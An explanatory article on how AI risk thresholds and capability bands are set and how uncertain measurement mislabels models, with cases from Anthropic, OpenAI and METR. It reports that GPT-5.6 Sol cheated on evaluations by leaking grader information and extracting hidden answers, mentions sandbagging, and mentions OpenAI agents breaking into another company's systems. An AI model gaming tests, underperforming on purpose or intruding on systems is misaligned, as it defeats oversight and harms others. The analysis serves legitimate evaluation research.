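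For now, Anterola and colleagues describe what a future cut point should look like. Experts would estimate a range for how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would repeatedly draw values from these ranges to simulate the overall effect. The cut point might be reached if AI doubled an attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulations. AI would also have to help at the hardest stages, because help at other stages changes the overall chance very little.

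#### Bayesian networks

Calculating with single values hides how uncertain each value is. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using *Bayesian networks* instead. These are diagrams of linked variables in which the probability of each variable depends on those leading into it. In their phishing example, the chance that an employee opens a malicious message depends on both how well a model writes and how well email filters work.

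In one study, 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, AI-written messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose filters stop 80% of ordinary messages but only 60% of AI-written ones. Then 2.4% of ordinary messages would succeed (20% of 12%), compared with 21.6% of AI-written ones (40% of 54%). If filters stopped 80% of the AI-written messages too, their success rate would halve to 10.8%. The network therefore includes defence, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

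A team can combine an expert estimate with new evidence by treating the estimate as a number of past observations, with a higher number for a more confident expert. If experts put a success rate at 30% and the team counts this as 20 observations, the estimate is equivalent to 6 successes in 20 attempts. A later trial with 16 successes in 20 attempts would bring the total to 22 in 40, or 55%. The team can also vary each input to see which one moves the risk most towards a limit.

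Jackson and colleagues offer their phishing network only as an illustration and do not derive a threshold. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn test results into probabilities and no record of intolerable outcomes to check a finished network against. They suggest partial checks, such as whether the network matches known attack patterns and would have predicted later incidents. Some of the available data is also biased, since security companies may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against. Even a perfect network would give only the probability of harm, and deciding how much is intolerable remains "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

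### The speed of progress

Some developers have defined cut points as a change from a baseline. The AI company Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework would have treated a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks, but a later version dropped the figure.

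A rate of change is especially useful for automated AI research, which has no single route to harm that researchers could model. Faster progress could worsen many other risks by leaving less time to build defences. Anterola and colleagues propose a floor at which AI makes progress at least five times as fast as its past trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If *C* is a model's score, *t* its release date and *r*<sub>0</sub> the company's past rate of improvement, the company crosses the floor when:

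$$\frac{C_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}}-t_{\text{old}}}\geq 5r_0$$

The two models must be at least three months apart. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about four months (134 days) earlier. The index therefore rose at 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progress was 2.66 times as fast, well short of five times.

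#### Twofold and fivefold acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires double the normal rate of progress, while OpenAI's wording implies at least a fivefold rate. Anterola and colleagues read Anthropic's test as covering a year and OpenAI's "several months" as three. On that reading, the two tests require the same amount of extra progress if both companies use the same baseline, even though Anthropic's seems much easier to cross.

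| Test | Speed | Period | Progress, in months at the normal rate | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times normal | 12 months | 24 | 12 months |
| Proposed floor | 5 times normal | 3 months | 15 | 12 months |

A company that crosses the floor also meets the twofold test, provided that it progresses at least at the normal rate for the rest of the year. But a company that progressed at three times the normal rate for a year would gain 24 extra months, twice what either test requires, without ever crossing the floor. The floor is easy to defend as a minimum that every company should accept, but it misses steady acceleration that Anthropic's test would catch.

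For Mythos Preview, a rate of 2.66 is above Anthropic's cut point, but over 134 days it produces only about seven months of extra progress. The company would have to sustain that rate for about seven months in total to gain 12 extra months. But Anthropic's test also counts progress that the company expects.

#### Choosing the baseline

The result depends on which period is treated as normal. METR got 1.9 measured against the rate before October 2025, while Anterola and colleagues got 2.66 using an older baseline and one strong recent model. These results fall on opposite sides of the cut point of 2.

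The baseline must also stay fixed. If progress sped up by 50% every year and a company compared each year only with the one before, it would always find a ratio of 1.5. After four years, progress would be five times as fast as at the start, but no comparison would have reached 2. Jackson and colleagues see the same danger when developers judge a new model only by how much risk it adds to existing ones, since the acceptable level can then rise with each release.

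A company could also stay under the floor by delaying a release. If Mythos Preview had come out 90 days later with the same score, the ratio would have been 1.6. Using the date a model became available internally would prevent this, but outsiders often don't know that date. Faster progress may also come from more computing power rather than AI doing research. Anterola and colleagues reply that rapid progress could justify extra precautions whatever its cause, because other risks would grow faster too.

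In the worked series, a rate test would single out model 6, as the ratio rule borrowed from kidney staging did. If the models came out three months apart, model 6's gain of 27 points would be 3.6 times the earlier average gain of 7.5, which would exceed a twofold threshold but not a fivefold one.

### Expert judgement

Experts supply many of the inputs to the other methods, and they can also set a cut point directly. In a typical procedure, each expert gives a private estimate, sees the others' estimates and reasons, and then revises their own. Someone then combines the revised estimates. If four experts thought that a model in the worked series became dangerous at scores of 50, 60, 65 and 85, the average would be 65. The published scheme should include the full range as well, because three of the experts would consider a model that scores 70 dangerous and the fourth would not.

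Experts are far from agreeing on a method, as a survey by Schuett and colleagues shows. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 379 specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The statement that thresholds need a justification averaged 1.42, but most of the particular justifications scored lower.

| Basis for the threshold | Type of threshold | Average agreement |
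|---|---|---|
| Models of how AI could lead to harm | Capability | 1.05 |
| Studies of how much AI improves people's performance | Capability | 0.61 |
| A limit on acceptable risk | Capability | 0.54 |
| Expert opinion | Risk | 0.63 |
| Thresholds in other industries | Risk | 0.61 |
| Costs and benefits | Risk | 0.59 |
| Risks that people accept in everyday life | Risk | −0.02 |

Survey respondents rated expert opinion, other industries' thresholds, and costs and benefits almost equally as ways to set a risk limit, so the survey gives little reason to prefer one of them. Respondents from companies were neutral on average (−0.08) about deriving capability thresholds from a risk limit, the approach that Koessler and colleagues recommend, while everyone else was mildly in favour (0.70).

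The specialists had clearer views on who should set the thresholds. They rejected thresholds set only by AI companies (−1.43) and supported panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people (1.08). They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). They opposed a single risk threshold (−0.67), were neutral about two tiers (0.02) and gave some support to more than two (0.50). They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00), mainly because risk estimates are unreliable.

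These results are about how to set thresholds, not where to put them. The survey predates the current company frameworks, and it had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so its questions may have made respondents more likely to accept them. Most importantly, experts can agree and still be wrong, and a panel on AI catastrophes has no outcomes to check its choices against.

### Where the methods disagree about one model

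Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much the choice of method can matter. It completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack but never finished it in ten attempts. It scored 152 on Anthropic's capability index, 7 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 73 days earlier.

| Method | Result for Opus 4.6 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm under public access | Over | $49.9 billion a year without any completed network attacks, compared with a limit of $1 billion |
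| At least one completed attack | Under | 0 of 10 |
| Success rate of 3.3%, derived from harm at large companies | Unclear | A model with a true rate of 5% would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time |
| Twice the normal rate of progress | Over on speed, but not yet sustained | 2.1 times as fast over 73 days |
| Five times the normal rate of progress | Under on speed | 2.1 times as fast, over less than the required three months |
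| Past outcomes | No result | No catastrophes to learn from |
| Costs of a mistake | Depends on the probability of danger | No reliable way to convert the test result into a probability |

The estimate of total harm assumes that Opus 4.6 would help with phishing and other common crimes as much as Mythos Preview would, which probably overstates Opus 4.6's help. But the estimate would have to fall by 98% to get under the limit, so it would still conflict with the attack test after a large correction.

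More testing could settle only some of these disagreements. About 90 failed attempts in a row would show with 95% confidence that the model's success rate was below 3.3%. More attempts would not reconcile the attack test with the total for harm, because most of that total comes from crimes the test doesn't measure. The tests of progress concern a different danger, so a model can pass the cyber tests and still be a sign that AI research is speeding up.

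A developer can use several methods together if it decides in advance what each one controls. The estimate of harm could determine who may use a model, the attack test could trigger stronger security, and the rate of progress could trigger a review of the whole research programme. If the developer decides only after seeing the results, it can choose whichever method allows the release.

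## Assigning a model to a band when the measurement is uncertain

Even with cut points fixed in advance, a developer sees only a model's test score, not its true ability. The difference between the two rarely matters when the score is far from every cut point, but near one it can put the model in a band that is too high (a false alarm) or too low (a miss).

### How a small error becomes a wrong label

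In the worked series, High begins at 50 of 100 tasks. A model's *true rate* is the share it would solve over a very large number of similar tasks. If the tasks are independent, the score follows the binomial distribution, as the exceptions do in the Basel scheme. Near the cut point, the score's standard deviation, or typical error, is five tasks. The table gives the chances that a model reaches 50 and that it reaches 40, a possible alert threshold.

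| True rate | Chance of scoring 50 or more | Chance of scoring 40 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Under 1% | 17% |
| 40% | 3% | 54% |
| 45% | 18% | 87% |
| 48% | 38% | 96% |
| 50% | 54% | 98% |
| 52% | 69% | 99% |
| 55% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 60% | 98% | Over 99% |

A model with a true rate of 48% belongs in Moderate but is labeled High 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 52% belongs in High but is labeled Moderate 31% of the time. No more than 3% of labels are wrong when a model's true rate is ten percentage points from the cut point. A scheme's overall error rate therefore depends on how many models fall near its cut points. In the worked series, five of the seven models score within two tasks of a cut point.

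Longer tests reduce sampling error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many tasks. The 48% model would still be placed in High 23% of the time with 400 tasks and 11% of the time with 1,000. Reducing that rate to 5% would take about 1,700 tasks.

Related tasks make the error larger. Suppose the 100 tasks formed 20 groups of five, and a model always solved or failed a whole group together. The test would give only as much information as 20 independent tasks, and a model with a true success rate of 45% would be placed in High 41% of the time instead of 18%.

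Real measurements can be less precise than this. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If a scheme had a cut point at four hours, the estimate would put the model below it, but the range would include values on both sides.

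A miss can also affect later models. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model derived from one it has already placed below High, unless it has reason to suspect a significant rise in capability. If the original model was wrongly placed below High, its smaller and specialised versions may also be released without the safeguards.

### Alert thresholds and their price

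An alert threshold of 40% catches most of the models that would miss a 50% threshold by chance. A model with a true rate of 50% scores below 40% only about 2% of the time, but below 50% almost half the time. The lower threshold also means more testing of weaker models, since a model with a true rate of 35% triggers the alert 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% does so more than half the time.

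This is a worthwhile tradeoff if closer testing costs much less than the response. Suppose the developer gives every model that scores at least 40 a second test of 1,000 fresh tasks, and uses that result to decide the label. The 48% model would be labeled High about 10% of the time instead of 38%, and the 35% model would need the second test only one time in six. Starting High at 40 would catch just as many dangerous models, but it would trigger the full response for the 35% model one time in six.

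The gap between the two cut points also has to allow for progress before the next test. A gap of ten tasks allows for little more than chance variation in the score. Suppose a model has a true rate of 41% now and its successor will have 50%, a gain typical of the early models in the worked series. The current model would fail to set off the alert 38% of the time. Lowering the alert threshold to 31 tasks would reduce that to 2%, but a model with a true rate of 35% would then set it off 83% of the time. No practical threshold would allow for a jump like the 27-point one between models 5 and 6, so a developer that expects such jumps has to test more often.

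Anthropic left a wide gap between its two cutoffs in May 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on two long virology tasks. A score below 50% counted towards ruling out the need for stronger safeguards, a score above 80% counted towards requiring them, and anything between called for more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one task and 63.5% on the other, both in the middle range. Anthropic still concluded from the evidence as a whole that Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold. That may well have been right, but outsiders can check little about such a decision unless the developer says in advance what further evidence will settle a case in the middle range.

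### Testing a model more than once

Developers often test several *checkpoints*, saved versions of a model from different points in its training. Each test is another chance for a score to cross the line by luck. If a model's true rate stays at 45% and the developer tests five checkpoints, there is a 64% chance that at least one scores 50 or more. A rule that uses the highest score would therefore usually put this model in the wrong band.

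Using the lowest score is worse for safety. A model with a true rate of 55% has a 51% chance of scoring below 50 at least once in five tests. A developer that tests such a model up to five times, stopping when it gets a low enough score, can therefore avoid a High rating about half the time without falsifying anything. To prevent this, the developer has to fix the number of tests and the way of combining them before it sees any results.

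Averaging all five results works much better if the model hasn't changed. With 500 tasks in total, a model with a true success rate of 45% averages 50% or more only 1.4% of the time. But checkpoints usually improve during training, and an average that includes the early ones would understate the final model's capability.

A developer could instead require a second test to confirm any High result. This would lower the 45% model's chance of a false High at each checkpoint from 18% to 3%. But a model with a true rate of 52%, which belongs in High, would get the label only 48% of the time instead of 69%. Because a second test reduces false alarms but increases misses, it suits expensive responses better than urgent ones.

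#### Different cut points for entering and leaving

Repeated testing can also make a label flip back and forth. With a single cutoff at 50%, two successive tests of a model whose true score is 48% give different labels 47% of the time. A developer would have to keep adding and removing safeguards for a model that had not changed.

The usual remedy, which engineers call *hysteresis*, is to make a band harder to leave than to enter. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. If a model entered High at 50 but left only when it scored below 40, the 48% model would have a 4% chance of leaving at each later test.

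The drawback is that a false alarm lasts longer. A 45% model that entered High by chance would take seven or eight more tests, on average, to leave. Two identical models could also carry different labels because one once scored high by chance, so a reader would need to know a model's history to interpret its label.

### Errors that a longer test cannot fix

Everything so far concerns *sampling error*, which comes from using a limited number of tasks. A test can also measure the wrong thing, and adding tasks then makes a wrong rating more likely. Suppose poor instructions cause a model with a true rate of 55% to solve only 45% of tasks. With 100 tasks, it would get its correct High rating 18% of the time by luck. With 1,000 tasks, it would almost never get it, and the developer would be more confident in the wrong rating.

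*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability. Developers often remove a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests before they test it, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI also uses the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. Elicitation can still fall short. On one of the virology tasks, Anthropic tested versions of its models trained to help with anything, and later found that the finished versions, with their refusals, scored higher. A model might also deliberately do worse when it is being tested, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's framework calls for a testing method that overcomes this or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

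Other errors push scores up. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, or it may find them in a way the test's designers did not intend. In Anthropic's computational biology tests, some models scored very highly by searching the literature or recalling what they had read, although the tests were meant to measure reasoning and the use of research software.

Results also depend on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs it through the tasks. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 on a set of laboratory research questions, the harness did not include search or bioinformatics tools, both of which an attacker could have. If a model scores 48 in one harness and 55 in another, both scores may be accurate, so a scheme has to specify which harness its cut point refers to.

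How a test scores repeated attempts matters just as much. On Anthropic's creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but taking its best answer from 30 attempts per question raised the score to 0.81. Anthropic used the average because an attacker who could not check the answers would not know which one to use. For the virology tasks, it reported results based on five attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each try would solve it at least once in five tries 83% of the time. Best-of-several scoring makes sense for attacks where failure is obvious and retrying is easy, such as breaking into a computer, but it exaggerates the danger where an attacker gets only one try.

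### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three results

METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a scoring rule can change a result. METR gave the model over 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would grade it with. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

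METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results under two other rules. A hypothetical cut point at 40 hours would give these labels.

| How the calculation treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Side of a 40-hour cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
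| As success | Over 270 hours | – | Above |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's band. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 40 and fails 30. If cheating counts as failure, the model scores 30%, in the middle of Moderate. If the developer leaves out the 40 tasks on which it cheated, it scores 30 out of 60, or 50%, exactly where High begins. If cheating counts as success, it scores 70%, well inside High.

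None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating attempts as failures probably understates a model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it never did. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. The best rule also depends on the risk in question. Breaking into the grading system is some evidence of a model's skill at hacking and its willingness to break rules, but no evidence that it can carry out a long research project.

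METR (2026) did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks that the instructions in its harness and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so another tester could get a different result from the same model. By Transformer's description, every task in the set is shorter than 40 hours, so a result near a 40-hour cutoff would be an extrapolation.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on further benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capability. This approach is reasonable when a test fails, but the label then depends on a judgement about the trend. A model that broke from the trend would be the hardest to recognise this way.

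### Who has to prove what

A developer that reports its uncertainty still has to pick a band, so it needs a rule for when the confidence interval includes a cut point. Under a *shown to be above* rule, a model enters the higher band only when the whole interval lies above the cut point. Under a *cannot be ruled out* rule, it enters when any part of the interval reaches the cut point. Neither of METR's intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol lies entirely above the 40-hour cut point, so the first rule would keep the model out of the higher band. The second would put it in on either interval, although the interval of 5 to 40 hours only just reaches the cut point.

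Choosing a rule has the same effect as moving the cut point. With 100 tasks and a 95% interval, a model must score about 60 under a rule that requires evidence that its true rate is above 50%, but only about 41 under a rule that requires that the rate could be above 50%. The two rules give different labels to five of the seven models in the worked series.

| Model | Score | Band from the score alone | Shown to be above | Cannot be ruled out |
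|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| 2 | 31 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3 | 40 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| 4 | 48 | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| 5 | 52 | High | Moderate | High |
| 6 | 79 | High | High | Critical |
| 7 | 81 | Critical | High | Critical |

No model is Critical if the developer has to show that a model is above the line to rate it Critical, but two are if the developer has to rule that out to rate it lower. Model 3 is so close to the edge that a slightly different formula for the interval would make it High too.

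Both rules make many mistakes near the cut point. Suppose a developer tests 100 models. Twenty have a true rate of 55% and belong in High, and the other 80 have a true rate of 45% and do not. The *shown to be above* rule puts about four models in High. Nearly all of them belong there, but about 16 others that belong are left out. The *cannot be ruled out* rule puts all 20 in High, along with about 65 that don't belong, so fewer than a quarter of its High labels are correct.

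The rules also give developers different incentives. If a model is rated High only when testing shows it is above the line, a developer can avoid the label by testing less. With only 25 tasks, a model would have to solve 18 (72%) before its interval lay entirely above 50%. Under the *cannot be ruled out* rule, the same test would put a model in High once it solved 8 tasks (32%), and the developer could avoid false alarms only by running a longer and better test. This is a strong reason to place the burden of proof on developers, who control the tests and know the most about them. The harm from missing a catastrophe is another reason, under the rule that sets a cut point by the harm each kind of mistake would do.

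The main weakness of the *cannot be ruled out* rule is that it depends on tests that models can still fail. Anthropic had planned to treat a score matching the experts' average of 22.1% on one set of virology questions as a warning. By May 2025 even its older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored above that, so the test could no longer rule anything out. If developers don't replace such tests, nearly every new model will enter the higher band, whether or not it is more dangerous.

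### Precautionary labels in practice

#### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stronger set of safeguards, without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required ASL-3 for any model that had reached a capability threshold, and also for any model it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

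The threshold concerned giving people with a basic technical education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The results were mixed.

| Test | Cut point for concern | Opus 4's result | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the model improves people's attack plans | Low risk up to 2.8 times, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | Below |
| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | Above |
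| Virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 72% | Between |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% | Higher | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Below |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | A complete, workable design | None | Below |
| Laboratory research questions | Human level in all four sets | Three of four | Below |

The trial of attack plans had the clearest link to the threshold, and Opus 4 scored below the lower of its two cut points. Anthropic nevertheless considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible because the trial was small, with 8 to 10 people in each group. Those with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and those with only the internet averaged 25% ± 13%. If the 13 points are the spread between individuals, the average of a group of nine is uncertain by about four points. Moving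 the internet group's average up or down by four points puts the ratio of the two averages between 2.2 and 3.0, a range that includes the lower cut point of 2.8. If the 13 points are the uncertainty in the average itself, the same calculation gives a range of 1.7 to 5.3, which includes both cut points.

The figure also depends on how the trial was run, since Anterola and colleagues list 1.82 for the same model. Everyone in the trial, with or without the model, made at least one critical mistake in their plan, so a ratio of scores can rise a lot even if every plan would still fail.

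Other evidence supported caution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had also decided before these results to apply stronger safeguards to its next top model, so that it would have them ready before they became necessary and could start learning how to improve them. The label therefore partly reflected Anthropic's wish to prepare, as well as its measurements of Opus 4.

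Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, quoted Anthropic's description of its decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional" and asked how the company had reached its conclusion. "Provisional" meant that Anthropic might remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic could therefore place the model in the band because of doubt but could move it out only after such a finding, which is a form of hysteresis. Before releasing the model, the company also had to rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. In a later account of its security research, Anthropic still called ASL-3 a precautionary decision.

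#### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI judged that GPT-5-Codex, a coding model from 2025, did not reach High in cybersecurity. The *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* called the later GPT-5.2-Codex "very capable" in that area but still below High. In February 2026, OpenAI released the closely related GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it was "treating as" High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model reached the threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that it did.

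The move from below High to High between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex may partly reflect a change in what the company could prove, not just a change in capability. The company had a finding that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High, but no such finding for GPT-5.3-Codex. It could therefore put two models of nearly equal capability in different bands.

The caveat was easy to lose because the label "High" was the same whether it reflected uncertainty or a finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported both his statement and the company's lack of definitive evidence, but then explained the rating to readers as what OpenAI "believes" the model can do. By August, OpenAI was describing a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as assessed at High, without mentioning precaution.

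#### Astra

Astra went through both stages publicly in the 25 days between OpenAI's first warning and its final designation. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, after a few days of tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

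OpenAI still responded immediately. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many tasks were still on hold while it moved them to more secure systems. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. Astra's rating did not cause all of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Astra was not involved in that incident.

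When OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, it described the evidence it had added. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, so the test was too easy to measure the limit of its ability. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the flaws during training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

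These results make the case much stronger than it was on 7 August, but the final label was still a judgement. One way to meet the threshold is to exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The definition gives no number for "many", and the examples in the announcement come from browser software and an operating system. OpenAI's summary that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step" is also slightly weaker than the definition's "without human intervention". The other way is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra had met.

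The controls had already started on 7 August, so the final designation changed less than its name suggests. Its main visible effect was that OpenAI at first released Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the rules before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it still described that update as future work.

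#### What a precautionary label tells a reader

A reader can learn from a precautionary label which safeguards a developer says it is using, and that its tests could not rule out a dangerous capability. The label doesn't give the probability that the model has that capability. Under the *cannot be ruled out* rule, fewer than a quarter of the High labels in the invented group of 100 models were correct. With a different mix of models or a better test, nearly all could be correct. A reader can't tell which situation applies without the score, its margin of error and the developer's rule for doubtful cases.

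A model's band does not show whether the model is safe to release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers usually apply two kinds of threshold in sequence. They first ask whether a model could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and then whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to train or release it. The band records only the answer to the first question. OpenAI, for example, announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

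Removing a precautionary label does not mean that a model has become safer. If Anthropic had returned Opus 4 to the weaker standard after more tests, the change would have reflected what the company had learned, while the model's capabilities stayed the same. Anyone who counts High models from year to year needs developers to mark which labels are findings and which are precautions, so that such changes can be separated from changes in the models.

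## How bands hide trends and create false ones

Someone who sees only the labels in the worked series has to guess the scores. The obvious guess is the middle of each band, about 35 for Moderate, 65 for High and 90 for Critical. These guesses stay flat for the first four models, then change by 30 points at model 5, 0 at model 6 and 25 at model 7. The true changes at those three models were 4, 27 and 2 points.

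Publishing other figures alongside the band labels doesn't always help. Counts of the models in a band, averages within a band, and scores from all-or-nothing tasks can also create false trends.

### A label that stays the same

In February 2026, OpenAI began treating its main new models as High in cybersecurity, and it still did when it released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Two tests that use simulated attacks give some idea of how much the models changed in that time. The first is OpenAI's own *cyber range*, a group of 15 scenarios in simulated networks. The second is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which Anterola and colleagues also used for their proposed floor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built this second test and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

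| Model | Cyber label | OpenAI scenarios passed, of 15 | AISI attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | 8 (53%) | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | High | 12 (80%) | Never |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March) | High | 11 (73%) | Never |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | High | 14 (93%) | 1 to 3 times in 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | High | – | – |

Dashes mark results missing from this comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the scenario results for all models from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.5, and reports that neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.4 completed the AISI attack. AISI shows those two models' progress only as lines on a chart. Neither can have averaged more than 16 of the 32 steps, because AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* names Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, as the best model after Mythos Preview.

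The AISI column is also less precise than it looks. GPT-5.3-Codex had only five full-length attempts in AISI's chart, and a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card reports one completion in ten attempts, Anterola and colleagues report two, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three. Those counts don't conflict much, since a model with the same 20% rate would complete one, two or three of ten attempts 77% of the time.

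Even with these gaps, the High label clearly covers models of different ability. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the same 11 long attack scenarios. The average success rate rose from 9% to 26%, and the average cost of a success fell by a factor of 2.7. The label also hid a small decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 as a step down from GPT-5.3-Codex on the cyber range, where it passed one fewer scenario.

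The label did move to High with GPT-5.3-Codex, but the model's gains over GPT-5.2-Codex were mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the earlier model fell short of High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three tries at each, that is a difference of about three attempts, which could easily be luck. The two models matched on hacking competition problems. Only the cyber range showed a large advance, from 8 scenarios to 12.

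#### Safeguards that change within the band

A constant label does little harm while the right response stays the same, as it did for the asteroid 2024 YR4, but OpenAI's response changed. The company expanded its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.5, adding protections against large-scale searches for software flaws, and then strengthened them again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that the safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Someone who read only the labels would miss both the rise in capability and the company's reaction to it.

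How much Sol added is less clear. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.6 family "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws that Sol discovered, and that Sol's cost per success was similar or slightly higher. These were different tests, so both descriptions may be right, and the label is consistent with either.

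#### Saturation

OpenAI's High label for cyber risk stopped separating even large models from small ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 Instant was the company's first Instant model to receive it. In July, OpenAI gave the label to all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In August, it gave the label to new versions of Sol and Luna. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber also received it, though The Next Web reported that this model was worse than ordinary Sol at discovering vulnerabilities. At least ten models or versions had the label before OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September.

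A label that every case shares keeps 0% of the variance, by the same measure of information used to choose the number of bands. The ratings in the other two areas didn't distinguish the models either. GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all rated High for biology and below High for self-improvement, so four releases in five months had identical ratings in every area.

Scores can saturate as well, which limits how much a developer gains by publishing them. GPT-5.5 failed only one of OpenAI's 15 scenarios, so the next model could pass at most one more. OpenAI also counts a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. A model that succeeds in 5% of trials would pass 56% of the time, and one that succeeds in 20% would pass 97%. Progress from 20% to 100% would therefore barely change the result. The same rule may explain why GPT-5.2-Codex passed a scenario about a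 leaked access token, the next two models failed it and GPT-5.5 passed it.

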